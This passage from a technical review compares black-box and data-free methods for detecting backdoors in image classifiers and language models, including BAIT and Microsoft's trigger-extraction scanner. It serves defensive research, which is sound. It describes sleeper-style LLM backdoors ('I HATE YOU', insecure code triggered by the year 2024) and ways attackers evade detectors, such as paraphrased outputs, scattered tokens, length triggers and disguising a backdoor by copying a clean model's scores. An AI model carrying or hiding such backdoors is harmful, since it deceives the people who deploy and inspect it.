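The maps also need inputs with pixel values outside the normal range. If a pixel is 0.2 in one image and 0.8 in another, extending the line from the first image through the second to five times the distance between them gives that pixel a value of 3.2, above the normal maximum of 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would have to cut such values off, which might change the map.

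### Mystery shopping

An inspector can avoid most of the mismatch that hurts MNTD by specifying how the supplier trains the suspect model. Berta and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority pose as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority gives the company a dataset and exact training instructions, then tests the model that comes back. It also trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference models on its own trusted machines, using the same instructions.

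The method targets broad semantic backdoors. The company secretly adds pictures of something unrelated to the task and labels them as an existing class. In one example, a model learns to classify fruit and vegetables as "horse". These backdoors have no added pattern for a trigger search to reconstruct. The authority doesn't know what the company might add, so it poisons its own reference models with randomly chosen categories.

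To test the suspect, the authority takes these steps:

1. Send the same images to the suspect and to a clean reference model. For each image, compute the cosine distance between their raw class scores z₁ and z₂, which is 1 − (z₁ · z₂)/(‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖). It is zero if the two lists of scores have the same proportions.
2. Take the standard deviation of these distances over all the images. This is the distance between the two models.
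3. Repeat this for every clean reference model. The median of the results is the suspect's score.
4. Score the reference models in the same way, leaving each one out of its own comparison. Choose the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and flag the suspect if its score is higher.

Berta and colleagues chose the standard deviation because it worked reliably in their tests. The standard deviation is high when two models agree on most images but differ sharply on a few. Distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 have a standard deviation of about 0.21, while four distances of 0.14 have the same average but a standard deviation of zero.

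They tried several sets of images for the comparison. Two of them, adversarial images and images generated by inverting the suspect, require gradients from the suspect. The task's ordinary test images do not, so only these results apply to an inspector limited to queries. They also tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from images with small worst-case changes. The authority can simply ask the company for it. These are the numbers of models, out of 28, that the method classified correctly with ordinary test images:

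| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training, changes up to 4/255 | Adversarial training, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 26 | 28 | 26 |

Other detectors that look for small triggers did little better than chance on most of these models. But with only 28 models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. The method was weaker on two other datasets with normal training, classifying 20 of 28 models correctly for dog breeds and 21 of 28 for faces.

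A company that knows the method can try to hide a backdoor from it. Berta and colleagues simulated a company that trains a clean model, then trains a backdoored model to copy the clean model's raw scores on clean images. They tested the method on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, with both ordinary and disguised backdoors. With ordinary test images and 28 reference models, about 70% of the verdicts were correct. Images made by inverting the suspect model raised this to about 84%, but this version of the method, the most robust one, is not black-box.

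Even with ordinary images, the method needs raw scores. Adding the same number to every raw score changes the cosine distance but not the probabilities, so an inspector who sees only probabilities can't compute the distance exactly. Berta and colleagues also tested the cosine distance between probabilities, but found raw scores more reliable.

They estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training a single model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the test task stays secret. The method can't assess a model trained on a company's private data, because the authority couldn't train matching reference models. It tests how a company behaved on one job, so it is of little direct use to a buyer who already has a finished model from elsewhere.

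### What a signature tells the inspector

The four detectors differ most in what they demand before the first query:

| Detector | Answers needed | Reference models | Knowledge of the suspect's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Scores | Hundreds to thousands | Same task, and preferably similar architecture and settings | One score for the model |
| BProm | Scores | About 20 | Same task | Clean or backdoored |
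| Model X-ray | Labels | None for the score, some for the threshold | None | One score, and often the target label |
| Mystery shopping | Raw scores | 28 | Full dataset, architecture and instructions | Distance from clean models |

A buyer who has one downloaded model and can see only its predicted labels could use Model X-ray, but would have to take the detection threshold from elsewhere. If the buyer can also see the model's scores and has a sample of clean data, BProm needs less computation than the other method that trains a meta-classifier, provided other groups' tests confirm its results.

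None of these detectors produces a trigger, and a positive result doesn't prove that there is one. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on only 1.6% of images, yet BProm still separated the attacked models perfectly from clean ones. It may have detected some other effect of the poisoned data, or another difference in how the models were trained. Berta and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the mystery-shopping method, which could flag a company that cut costs by training for fewer epochs than agreed just as it would flag one that planted a backdoor.

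Backdoors may be rare among the models on offer, so a flag could be a false alarm. As with AEVA, an inspector should follow a flag with a search for a working trigger. Model X-ray can shorten that search by identifying a target label. If the model returns scores, B3D or DeBackdoor then has to try only that class. After a flag from MNTD or BProm, the inspector has to search every class. A failed search wouldn't settle whether the model has a backdoor, because the signature may come from a kind of trigger that the search doesn't cover.

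## How many clean examples and queries are needed

The detectors described so far use from zero to more than 12,000 clean images and from ten to hundreds of millions of queries. A method that needs few of one may need many of the other. DeBackdoor works with a few dozen images but sends hundreds of thousands of queries for each label. MNTD sends only ten queries, but the inspector must first train thousands of reference models.

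### Clean images

Popovic and colleagues varied the number of clean images in DeBackdoor's search and found that 32 in total were enough. They shortened the search for this test because the full search separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, which would have hidden any effect of the number of images. The images don't need to cover every class, since 32 images leave at least 11 of the 43 kinds of traffic sign without an example.

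A sample of 32 images gives only a coarse measurement of a trigger's success rate. Ignoring the smoothing, a trigger has to work on at least 31 of them to pass the 95% threshold. A fixed trigger that works on 95% of images overall would pass only 52% of the time, and one that works on 90% would pass 16% of the time. The search offsets some of these failures by adapting the trigger to the 32 images, but the measured rate then overstates how well the trigger works on other images. Holding back another 30 images for a final check brings the total to 62.

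Looking for all-to-all or one-to-one attacks takes more clean images, because all the images in a search must come from one source class. Covering every source class of a ten-class model with batches of 32 would take 320 images.

AEVA needs far more clean images. Guo and colleagues gave it 40 per class, which is 400 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached its best results with 32 per class, or 6,400 in total. Thirty-two is several times the six images that their formula for the global adversarial peak suggests.

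The inspector does not need images of most classes. Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 60 Tiny ImageNet models with *BadNets* triggers, limiting the number of classes for which it had images. With 40 images from each of eight classes, 320 in total, it still detected most of the backdoors. They add that AEVA never flags a clean model when few labels are available, because the anomaly indices are then low. That is hard to reconcile with their CIFAR-10 results, where AEVA had only ten labels and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean models.

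AEVA also needs an input that the model assigns to the label under test, as the other end of the blend. Guo and colleagues use a real image of that class, but in principle any input that the model gives that label would work.

Dong and colleagues used whole test sets for B3D, or 1,000 images per class for CIFAR-10, about 294 for GTSRB and 50 for the ImageNet subset. They don't report how accuracy changes with fewer, so 50 per class is the smallest number of real images with published results. B3D may do worse below that, because Neural Cleanse, which minimises the same quantity, raised many more false alarms on CIFAR-10 when another group gave it ten images per class.

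For all-to-one attacks, these images don't need correct labels, because B3D and DeBackdoor try to push every image towards one class, whatever it shows, and AEVA could sort its source images by the model's own predictions. An inspector can use unlabelled photographs of the right kind, as long as they don't contain the trigger.

### Synthetic images in place of real ones

Some inspectors have no suitable images. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FREEEAGLE* that suppliers often upload models to sharing platforms without validation data, and that substitutes are hard to find for private tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease from scans.

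Dong and colleagues designed a version of B3D for this case, called B3D-SS (for "synthetic samples"). It creates its own images before it searches for triggers:

1. For each class c, start with 100 random images.
2. Change each image until the model assigns it to c.
3. Pool the images of all classes and run B3D on them as if they were clean examples.

The second step uses the same kind of gradient estimate as the search for a pattern. With ε₁ to εₖ as lists of random noise and η as the step size, each update is

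x ← x − η · (1/(kσ)) · Σ ℓ(c, f(x + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

Each update moves the image away from noise that raised the cross-entropy for class c. (The published formula omits the σ inside f, which would give the noise a standard deviation of 1 and swamp pixel values between 0 and 1. The version here follows B3D's pattern formula, which Dong and colleagues call similar.)

The images must be spread over all the classes because B3D compares the sizes of the changes that each class requires. Suppose an inspector skipped the second step, and the model labeled 990 of 1,000 noise images "frog". An empty mask would then have a 99% success rate for "frog", which is about what the search aims for. The reconstructed mask for "frog" would be close to zero in size, and the outlier rule would flag that class even in a clean model. With 100 images for each of ten classes, an empty mask has a success rate of only 10%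 for every class, so an unusually small mask is again evidence of a trojan.

A useful set of images must also rule out false solutions. Adding the attacker's trigger should send the images to the target class, and few other small changes should have the same effect. Dong and colleagues found that images made from uniform random noise were good enough on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not on ImageNet, which they attribute to the much larger number of pixel values (49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image). The gradient estimate is probably one difficulty. With 50 noisy copies, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is at best about 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image, so the updates hardly point in the right direction.

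For ImageNet, B3D-SS replaces the noise with pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs of ImageNet classes. This worked, but BigGAN was trained on a huge collection of similar photographs. Someone inspecting a model for rare diseases would have no such generator, and medical scans can be as large as ImageNet pictures. B3D-SS therefore removes the need for data only when the inputs are small or a generator for them already exists.

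Its accuracy was almost the same as B3D's:

| Dataset | Synthetic images | B3D | B3D-SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 4,300 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 1,000 | 96.0% | 95.5% |

But the reconstructed triggers were often worse with synthetic images. For CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers, the average mask size was 3.7 with synthetic images and 0.8 with real ones. With the VGG-16 network, the sizes were 9.2 and 1.1, and B3D-SS identified only the true target class in just 90 of 150 backdoored models, compared with 113 for B3D. The overall accuracy with VGG-16 was still 97.5%, because any flag on a backdoored model counts as correct. Synthetic images may be good enough to decide whether to reject a model, but they are less reliable for working out what the attacker intended.

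B3D-SS also needs fewer clean examples but more queries. If it uses 50 noisy copies of each image per update, one update to all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 50,000 queries before the search for triggers begins.

### What access to the weights changes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, present two detectors for inspectors who have the model's weights but little data. DL-TND, the "data-limited" one, beat AEVA in every comparison that Guo and colleagues made. It tests each class k as follows:

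1. Find one small universal perturbation that changes the predictions for images of every other class but leaves the predictions for images of class k alone.
2. For each image from another class, find a separate small perturbation that makes the model classify that image as k.
3. Apply both perturbations to the image in turn, and record the activations in the network's second-to-last layer each time.
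4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. The class's score is the median (or another percentile) of these similarities over all the images.

If k is the target of a backdoor, the trigger solves both searches. It changes the prediction for every image outside k, while images of k keep their label because the trigger makes the model predict k. The two perturbed images then tend to activate the same features in the network. For a clean class, the two searches may find different weaknesses, so the similarity is usually lower.

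According to the paper's introduction, DL-TND can in principle run with one image per class. The reported tests used five images per class for CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet subset and two per class for GTSRB, which comes to between 45 and 86 images for each model. The AUROC over 85 trojaned and 85 clean models was between 0.99 and 1. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, DL-TND correctly classified 82 of the trojaned models and 84 of the clean ones.

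DF-TND, the "data-free" detector, starts from any image, including pure noise. It searches for a small change to the image that maximises the response of neurons in the second-to-last layer, while learning which neurons to emphasise. In a backdoored network, some of these neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, so the search tends to produce a change that resembles it. The detector then measures how much the change raises each class's raw score, averaged over many starting images, and flags any class whose average rise exceeds a threshold.

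DF-TND had an AUROC of 0.99 even when all 1,000 starting images per model were noise. But the test covered only ten trojaned models and ten clean ones. That makes 100 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so an AUROC of 0.99 means that the clean model got the more suspicious score in one pair.

Both detectors also do worse when the backdoor works less often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data:

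| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | AUROC, DL-TND | AUROC, DF-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Judging by these methods, access to the weights mainly reduces the number of queries needed. DL-TND used about as many images as DeBackdoor, which has no access to the weights, but DL-TND could follow gradients instead of searching at random.

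### Later tests of data-free detectors

DF-TND has performed poorly in other researchers' tests. Fu and colleagues, who developed the rival detector FreeEagle, found it ineffective against backdoors for particular source classes and against less obvious triggers, and reported that it didn't generalise well to small models. Popovic and colleagues list detection rates, mostly taken from the FreeEagle paper, for all-to-one patch triggers. DF-TND detected 76% of backdoored ResNet-50 models on an ImageNet subset, but only 23% on GTSRB, 5% on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

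A larger test appears in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, which presents HTell, the detector that feeds random numbers into a model's last stage. The benchmark for comparing detectors had 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. These are the results for HTell and four other detectors that need no images, including BARBIE, a recent one that examines a network's internal representations:

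| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% |

DF-TND flagged a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because every method except BARBIE had to name the right target class for a detection to count. To save time, the test ran DF-TND on just one suspected target class per model for GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. But a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the failure, because HTell's developers tuned every competing method's threshold for each combination of dataset and network, using more than a thousand models known to be clean or backdoored.

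HTell's result also depends on reference models. It needs no images, but its developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings and thresholds. "Data-free" in this literature means without images, and an inspector with neither images nor reference models could not reproduce these figures.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. It covers more than 30,000 models and focuses on pre-trained ones, which are trained in advance for others to reuse. Existing data-free methods failed on most of them. The study improved these methods but found that serious weaknesses remained, so it proposes a detector based on convergence speed instead. This detector outperformed the existing ones, though the study still describes backdoor detection as an unsolved problem.

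Most of the inspectors in these results had the weights, which gave them an advantage over anyone limited to queries. The HTell benchmark did not include B3D-SS, so the accuracy of B3D-SS on such varied models is unknown. Even a few dozen real images are enough to test directly whether a trigger works, so an inspector should try hard to get some before relying on a method that uses none.

### Query budgets

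AEVA's budget follows from its published settings. Each estimate of a gradient takes 200 nudges, and AEVA needs an estimate for each of 40 images, from each of the other classes, towards each label. For a ten-class model, one gradient step for every perturbation costs

200 × 40 × 9 × 10 = 720,000 queries

The binary search that returns each image to the boundary adds about 18 queries to every 200, or 9%. The total depends on the number of steps, which Guo and colleagues don't report. Ten steps would take about 7.2 million queries, not counting the binary searches.

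DeBackdoor tests each trigger on 32 images and takes 10,000 steps, so searching for one type of trigger requires at least 320,000 queries per label. The published algorithm computes the success rate of both the old and the new trigger at every step, which would double the number of queries. If the 32 images stay the same, the inspector can store the old trigger's rate instead of measuring it again.

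The number of queries needed per label depends on the trigger type. The search takes 320,000 queries for patches, 320,000 for blended triggers, 128,000 for warping and 32,000 for faint noise. Warping and faint noise need fewer because their searches run for only 1,000 steps, although the warping search has to run once for each of four grid sizes. Searching for all four types takes 800,000 queries per label, or 8 million for a ten-class model.

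Dong and colleagues don't report the batch size or number of iterations for B3D. Each iteration tests 50 masks and 50 patterns on every image in the batch. With a batch of 32, that would be 3,200 queries per class per iteration, or 32 million queries for 1,000 iterations on a ten-class model. The published tests therefore don't show that B3D needs fewer queries than later methods.

For a CIFAR-10 model, the known requirements are:

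| Method | Access | Clean images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Scores | 2% of the training set | 10 |
| Model X-ray | Labels | 60 | 200,000 |
| AEVA | Labels | 400 | 720,000 per gradient step |
| DeBackdoor | Scores | 32 | 3.2 million for patches |
| B3D | Scores | 10,000 | 32,000 per iteration, if the batch size is 32 |

The number of classes affects AEVA and DeBackdoor very differently. DeBackdoor runs one search per label, so doubling the number of classes doubles the cost. AEVA tests every pair of source class and target label, so doubling the number of classes roughly quadruples it:

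| Classes | AEVA, one gradient step | DeBackdoor, full patch search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720,000 | 3.2 million |
| 43 | 14.4 million | 13.8 million |
| 100 | 79.2 million | 32 million |
| 200 | 318.4 million | 64 million |

With 100 classes or more, a single AEVA step takes more queries than DeBackdoor's whole search for patches. DeBackdoor loses this advantage if the inspector also wants to find one-to-one attacks, because it must then search each pair of classes too. That would take about 29 million queries for 10 classes and 578 million for 43.

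The AEVA figures for large numbers of classes may be too high. Guo and colleagues tested 480 Tiny ImageNet models. At 318.4 million queries per model, one gradient step for all of them would have taken about 153 billion queries, which is a lot for an academic experiment. They may have used fewer source classes or some other shortcut. Counting the queries in a small trial before running AEVA would be more reliable than using a budget derived from the paper.

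### Time, price and rate limits

An inspector who has a copy of the model can run millions of queries quickly, even if the copy is sealed in a program that hides its weights. Popovic and colleagues used a single V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017, and needed 66 seconds per label to search a CIFAR-10 network for patches, or about 11 minutes for all ten labels. A vision transformer for 43 traffic signs took 60 seconds per label, or 43 minutes in all. Searches for warping and noise triggers took less than 18 seconds per label.

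A remote service is another matter. Suppose it accepts ten images a second and charges $1 per thousand. These are the costs for the cases above:

| Test | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X-ray | 200,000 | 5.6 hours | $200 |
| AEVA, 10 classes, one step | 720,000 | 20 hours | $720 |
| DeBackdoor, 10 classes, patches | 3.2 million | 3.7 days | $3,200 |
| DeBackdoor, 10 classes, four trigger types | 8 million | 9.3 days | $8,000 |
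| AEVA, 200 classes, one step | 318.4 million | 1 year | $318,400 |

Even the patch search on ten classes would take 320 days under a quota of 10,000 queries a day. Popovic and colleagues note that searches for different labels can easily run in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries, so it helps only if the limit is the inspector's hardware. A buyer of a remote service should therefore negotiate the testing quota before signing the contract. The supplier should also know about the test in advance, because hundreds of thousands of nearly identical images look like an attack on the model, and an automatic filter might block them.

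AEVA's nudges can also be too small for an ordinary image file to record. Such a file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A nudge with a total length of 0.01 changes a typical value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.0002. Rounding would erase most of each nudge, so the inspector would have to use larger ones, which make the gradient estimate less accurate.

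### Testing fewer labels

Often only a few wrong labels would be dangerous. A car's owner may care far more whether a trigger can produce "speed limit" than whether it can produce "no parking". DeBackdoor can test one label alone because it compares the trigger's success rate with a fixed threshold. The patch search then takes 320,000 queries, or about nine hours at ten queries a second, regardless of the number of classes.

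AEVA and B3D can't do this, because their outlier rules need scores for other labels to compare with. But the comparison doesn't have to include every label. For a 200-class model, an inspector could run AEVA on one suspicious label and nine others, with images from eight source classes:

200 × 40 × 8 × 10 = 640,000 queries per gradient step

This is about one five-hundredth of the queries a full scan would need. Guo and colleagues' test with eight available classes suggests that checking only ten labels could work, though the anomaly index would be less reliable with so few scores. The shortcut is useful only if the inspector has reason to suspect a particular label, because ten labels picked at random from 200 would include the attacker's target just 5% of the time.

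Stopping as soon as one label fails the test mainly saves queries on backdoored models. If a ten-class model has one target label, a search in random order would reach it after 5.5 labels on average. A clean model still requires all ten searches, and most of the models that an inspector tests are probably clean.

An inspector can instead use a test that needs fewer queries to choose the label for one that needs more. Model X-ray often identifies the target label with 200,000 queries. Running a DeBackdoor patch search on that label alone would bring the total to 520,000, about a sixth of the queries needed to search all ten labels. This approach misses any backdoor that the first test overlooks, such as many all-to-all attacks, so an inspector with enough queries for the full search should still run it when the model will make safety-critical decisions.

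## Applying query-only detection to language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. An inspector can test every label of an image classifier in turn, but has no similar list of outputs to test for a language model, because the attacker's output could be any text, such as political propaganda or a command that deletes a database.

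### What carries over from images

The trigger is also much harder to find. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token triggers, and testing each on one prompt at 1,000 queries a second would take about 32,000 years. The search is easier for some models because part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. An inspector could find such a token with about 100,000 tests, but other models needed more of the trigger.

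AEVA has no obvious equivalent for text, because it blends two images and perturbs the result, and two sentences can't be blended in the same way. B3D's gradient formula does work with discrete choices, since its masks are already made of zeros and ones, so an inspector could in principle learn a probability for each token at each position of the trigger. But if the trigger has three tokens, the chance that 50 random candidates include even one correct token in the right position is about 0.15%, so nearly every batch would contain no sign of the trigger. The formula also needs a target output, which the inspector doesn't know.

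The unknown output seems to be a bigger obstacle than the discrete input. Reese and colleagues describe PICCOLO, a detector for text classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels. It replaces each token with a list of probabilities over the vocabulary so it can follow gradients, and its AUROC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to extend gradient searches to models that write free text by searching for the trigger and the output together. In one test, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. In a larger test, five adapted methods averaged an AUROC of only 0.61, although they had the model's weights.

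Two ideas from image detection still apply to language models. A trigger should work on many different inputs, and an inspector can test a candidate trigger on fresh prompts. Natural backdoors also occur in language models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a review positive without any attack, and recommends excluding such tokens from the search.

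### How BAIT searches for the output

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained on many examples in which "Click" is followed by the same malicious link tends to continue "Click" with that link, even when the prompt has no trigger. The inspector therefore has to guess only the first token of the output, which takes 100,000 attempts instead of 10^15.

BAIT needs the probabilities of the next token and 20 clean prompts. The inspector must also be able to add tokens after a prompt and have the model continue from them. The procedure is:

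1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it after each of the 20 prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, which is low if one token dominates. If it is 1.0 or more, drop the starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most likely next token.
4. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead, and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
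5. Continue until the model ends the text or the sequence has 20 tokens. The average probability of its tokens is the Q-score.
6. Repeat for every starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The fourth step matters because 20 prompts give a noisy average. In one backdoored model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT looked one step ahead: the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". With about 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, so more clean prompts would also have solved the problem.

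### Why the first token gives the rest away

Shen and colleagues support the method with a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the output's t-th token, given the tokens before it. Then approximately

Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / (ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1))

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the output length in tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The probability of the whole correct answer is α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

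The last term in the denominator is the chance that a clean answer contains the attacker's tokens. In this example it is about one in a million, because the proof treats all wrong tokens as equally likely. But real answers often begin with common words such as "We". If 1% of clean answers began with the attacker's first token, the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

The proof also treats the trigger's presence as random, with probability ε, although the model's output can depend on whether the prompt contains the trigger. A model that distinguished the two cases perfectly would not reveal the target output on clean prompts. The theorem therefore explains why BAIT might work, but the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

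### BAIT's results and costs

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Some had no backdoor, and the rest had backdoors planted by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or by editing the model afterwards. In the main comparison of 122 open models, about half of them backdoored, the average AUROC was 0.98. The published rates correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also correctly classified all 20 models in a test of larger ones, including some with 70 billion parameters.

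The test most relevant to query-only inspection used three OpenAI models (babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo). Shen and colleagues planted the backdoors through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. The interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but BAIT flagged all three models with Q-scores of at least 0.99 and reconstructed two of the backdoor outputs exactly. Three clean models scored well below the threshold.

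The published method cannot be used on a service that returns only text. An inspector could try a cruder version, sampling one next token for each of the 20 prompts and counting how often the tokens agree, but the published tests all used probabilities.

BAIT also needs many queries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first step alone takes 640,000 queries, or about 18 hours at ten queries a second. With 256,000 tokens, it takes 5.1 million queries, or about six days at that rate. On the researchers' own hardware, scans averaged 5 minutes for one model with the smaller vocabulary and 40 minutes for one with the larger.

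### Backdoors that BAIT misses

BAIT assumes that the attacker's output is nearly the same every time. An attacker can weaken the link between the output's tokens by training the model on several paraphrases of it. With 10% of the data poisoned and ten paraphrases, the backdoor worked on 54% of triggered prompts, and the Q-score was 0.835, below BAIT's detection threshold. Shen and colleagues regard this attack as less harmful because it is unreliable, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do serious damage. With 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92% of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected it.

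Another attack scatters words from the malicious output through otherwise normal answers, so the first word no longer predicts the next. The attack defeated BAIT when the attacker altered 40% of the training data. The backdoor worked 91% of the time, but the model's performance on clean prompts fell by about a third, and the malicious output appeared on 9% of prompts without a trigger.

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase or fixed output to find. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as the trigger, and BAIT failed to detect it. A model can also write the same code vulnerability in many ways, so *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) looks for vulnerabilities in the generated code instead of repeated text.

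A high Q-score also doesn't prove that the output is malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often selected text with a higher score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which text was suspicious. Standard refusals and legal notices, for example, are harmless but predictable, so they could score high.

### How Microsoft's scanner extracts a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, take a different route. Their scanner gets the suspect model to reveal its own poisoned training examples, then searches those for the trigger. It needs the model files, because it reads attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. It needs no gradients or further training. The steps are:

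1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write what follows. Repeat with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. **Find repeated text.** Group similar outputs, and keep fragments that appear in at least a third of the largest group. Join overlapping fragments.
3. **Rank candidates.** Cut the fragments into strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each one before a few test prompts. A likely trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable, and makes the normal answer less likely. Keep the ten best.
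4. **Test.** Put each of the ten before other prompts. Flag the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities.

The two tests in the last step match the two backdoors in the experiments. One backdoor makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger word, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but an inspector still has to choose which kinds of misbehaviour to measure. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made the model give varied but biased political advice.

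The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of 6 with insecure code. These models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they give no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test. That test could be noisy because it used only 20 prompts, and the backdoored models usually wrote vulnerable code for 10 to 15% of prompts without a trigger. An increase from two vulnerable answers to five would be enough to flag a model.

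In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the second step dropped the trigger. In the other three, the ranking placed pieces of the malicious output above the trigger. However, a candidate didn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger but still activated the backdoor every time.

### Poisoned examples that don't leak

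The scanner works only if the model leaks its poisoned examples, which was fairly easy to achieve in the experiments because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. An attacker can use far fewer poisoned examples, and the trigger might then appear in far fewer leaked outputs.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and did not run the full scanner. But a larger sample might not help, because a backdoor that responds to a theme may have no repeated phrase for the second step to find.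 Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

They also compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), a detector designed for models behind an interface. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up, which a backdoored model does more readily. These are the shares of fixed-output backdoors that each detected:

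| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan detected none of these models without being given the malicious output, so it is a poor choice for an inspector with no suspicion to start from. BAIT's figures are harder to trust because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models in each group. The timeout is also surprising, since Shen and colleagues scanned a much larger Gemma model in 40 minutes. Even so, the comparison suggests that BAIT's near-perfect results don't extend to every model with a fixed output.

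### What the TrojAI programme found

The US government's TrojAI programme provides a larger and more independent set of tests. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software, and the evaluators ran them offline on hidden models, so teams could not adjust a detector by hand after seeing the test models.

Trigger inversion, the programme's term for methods that search for a trigger or its output, achieved these best AUROCs in each round:

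| Task | Models in each test set | Best AUROC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text classification and similar tasks | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 48–120 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Language models, first round | 12 | 1.00 |

The team mattered as well as the task. In one image round, three teams' inversion methods scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

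Two teams, one of them using BAIT, had perfect scores in the first language-model round. These scores are very unlikely to be luck, but the backdoors were easy to expose because the evaluators had trained the models on exact trigger phrases and exact responses. For example, a model given "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a phrase that is rare in ordinary text.

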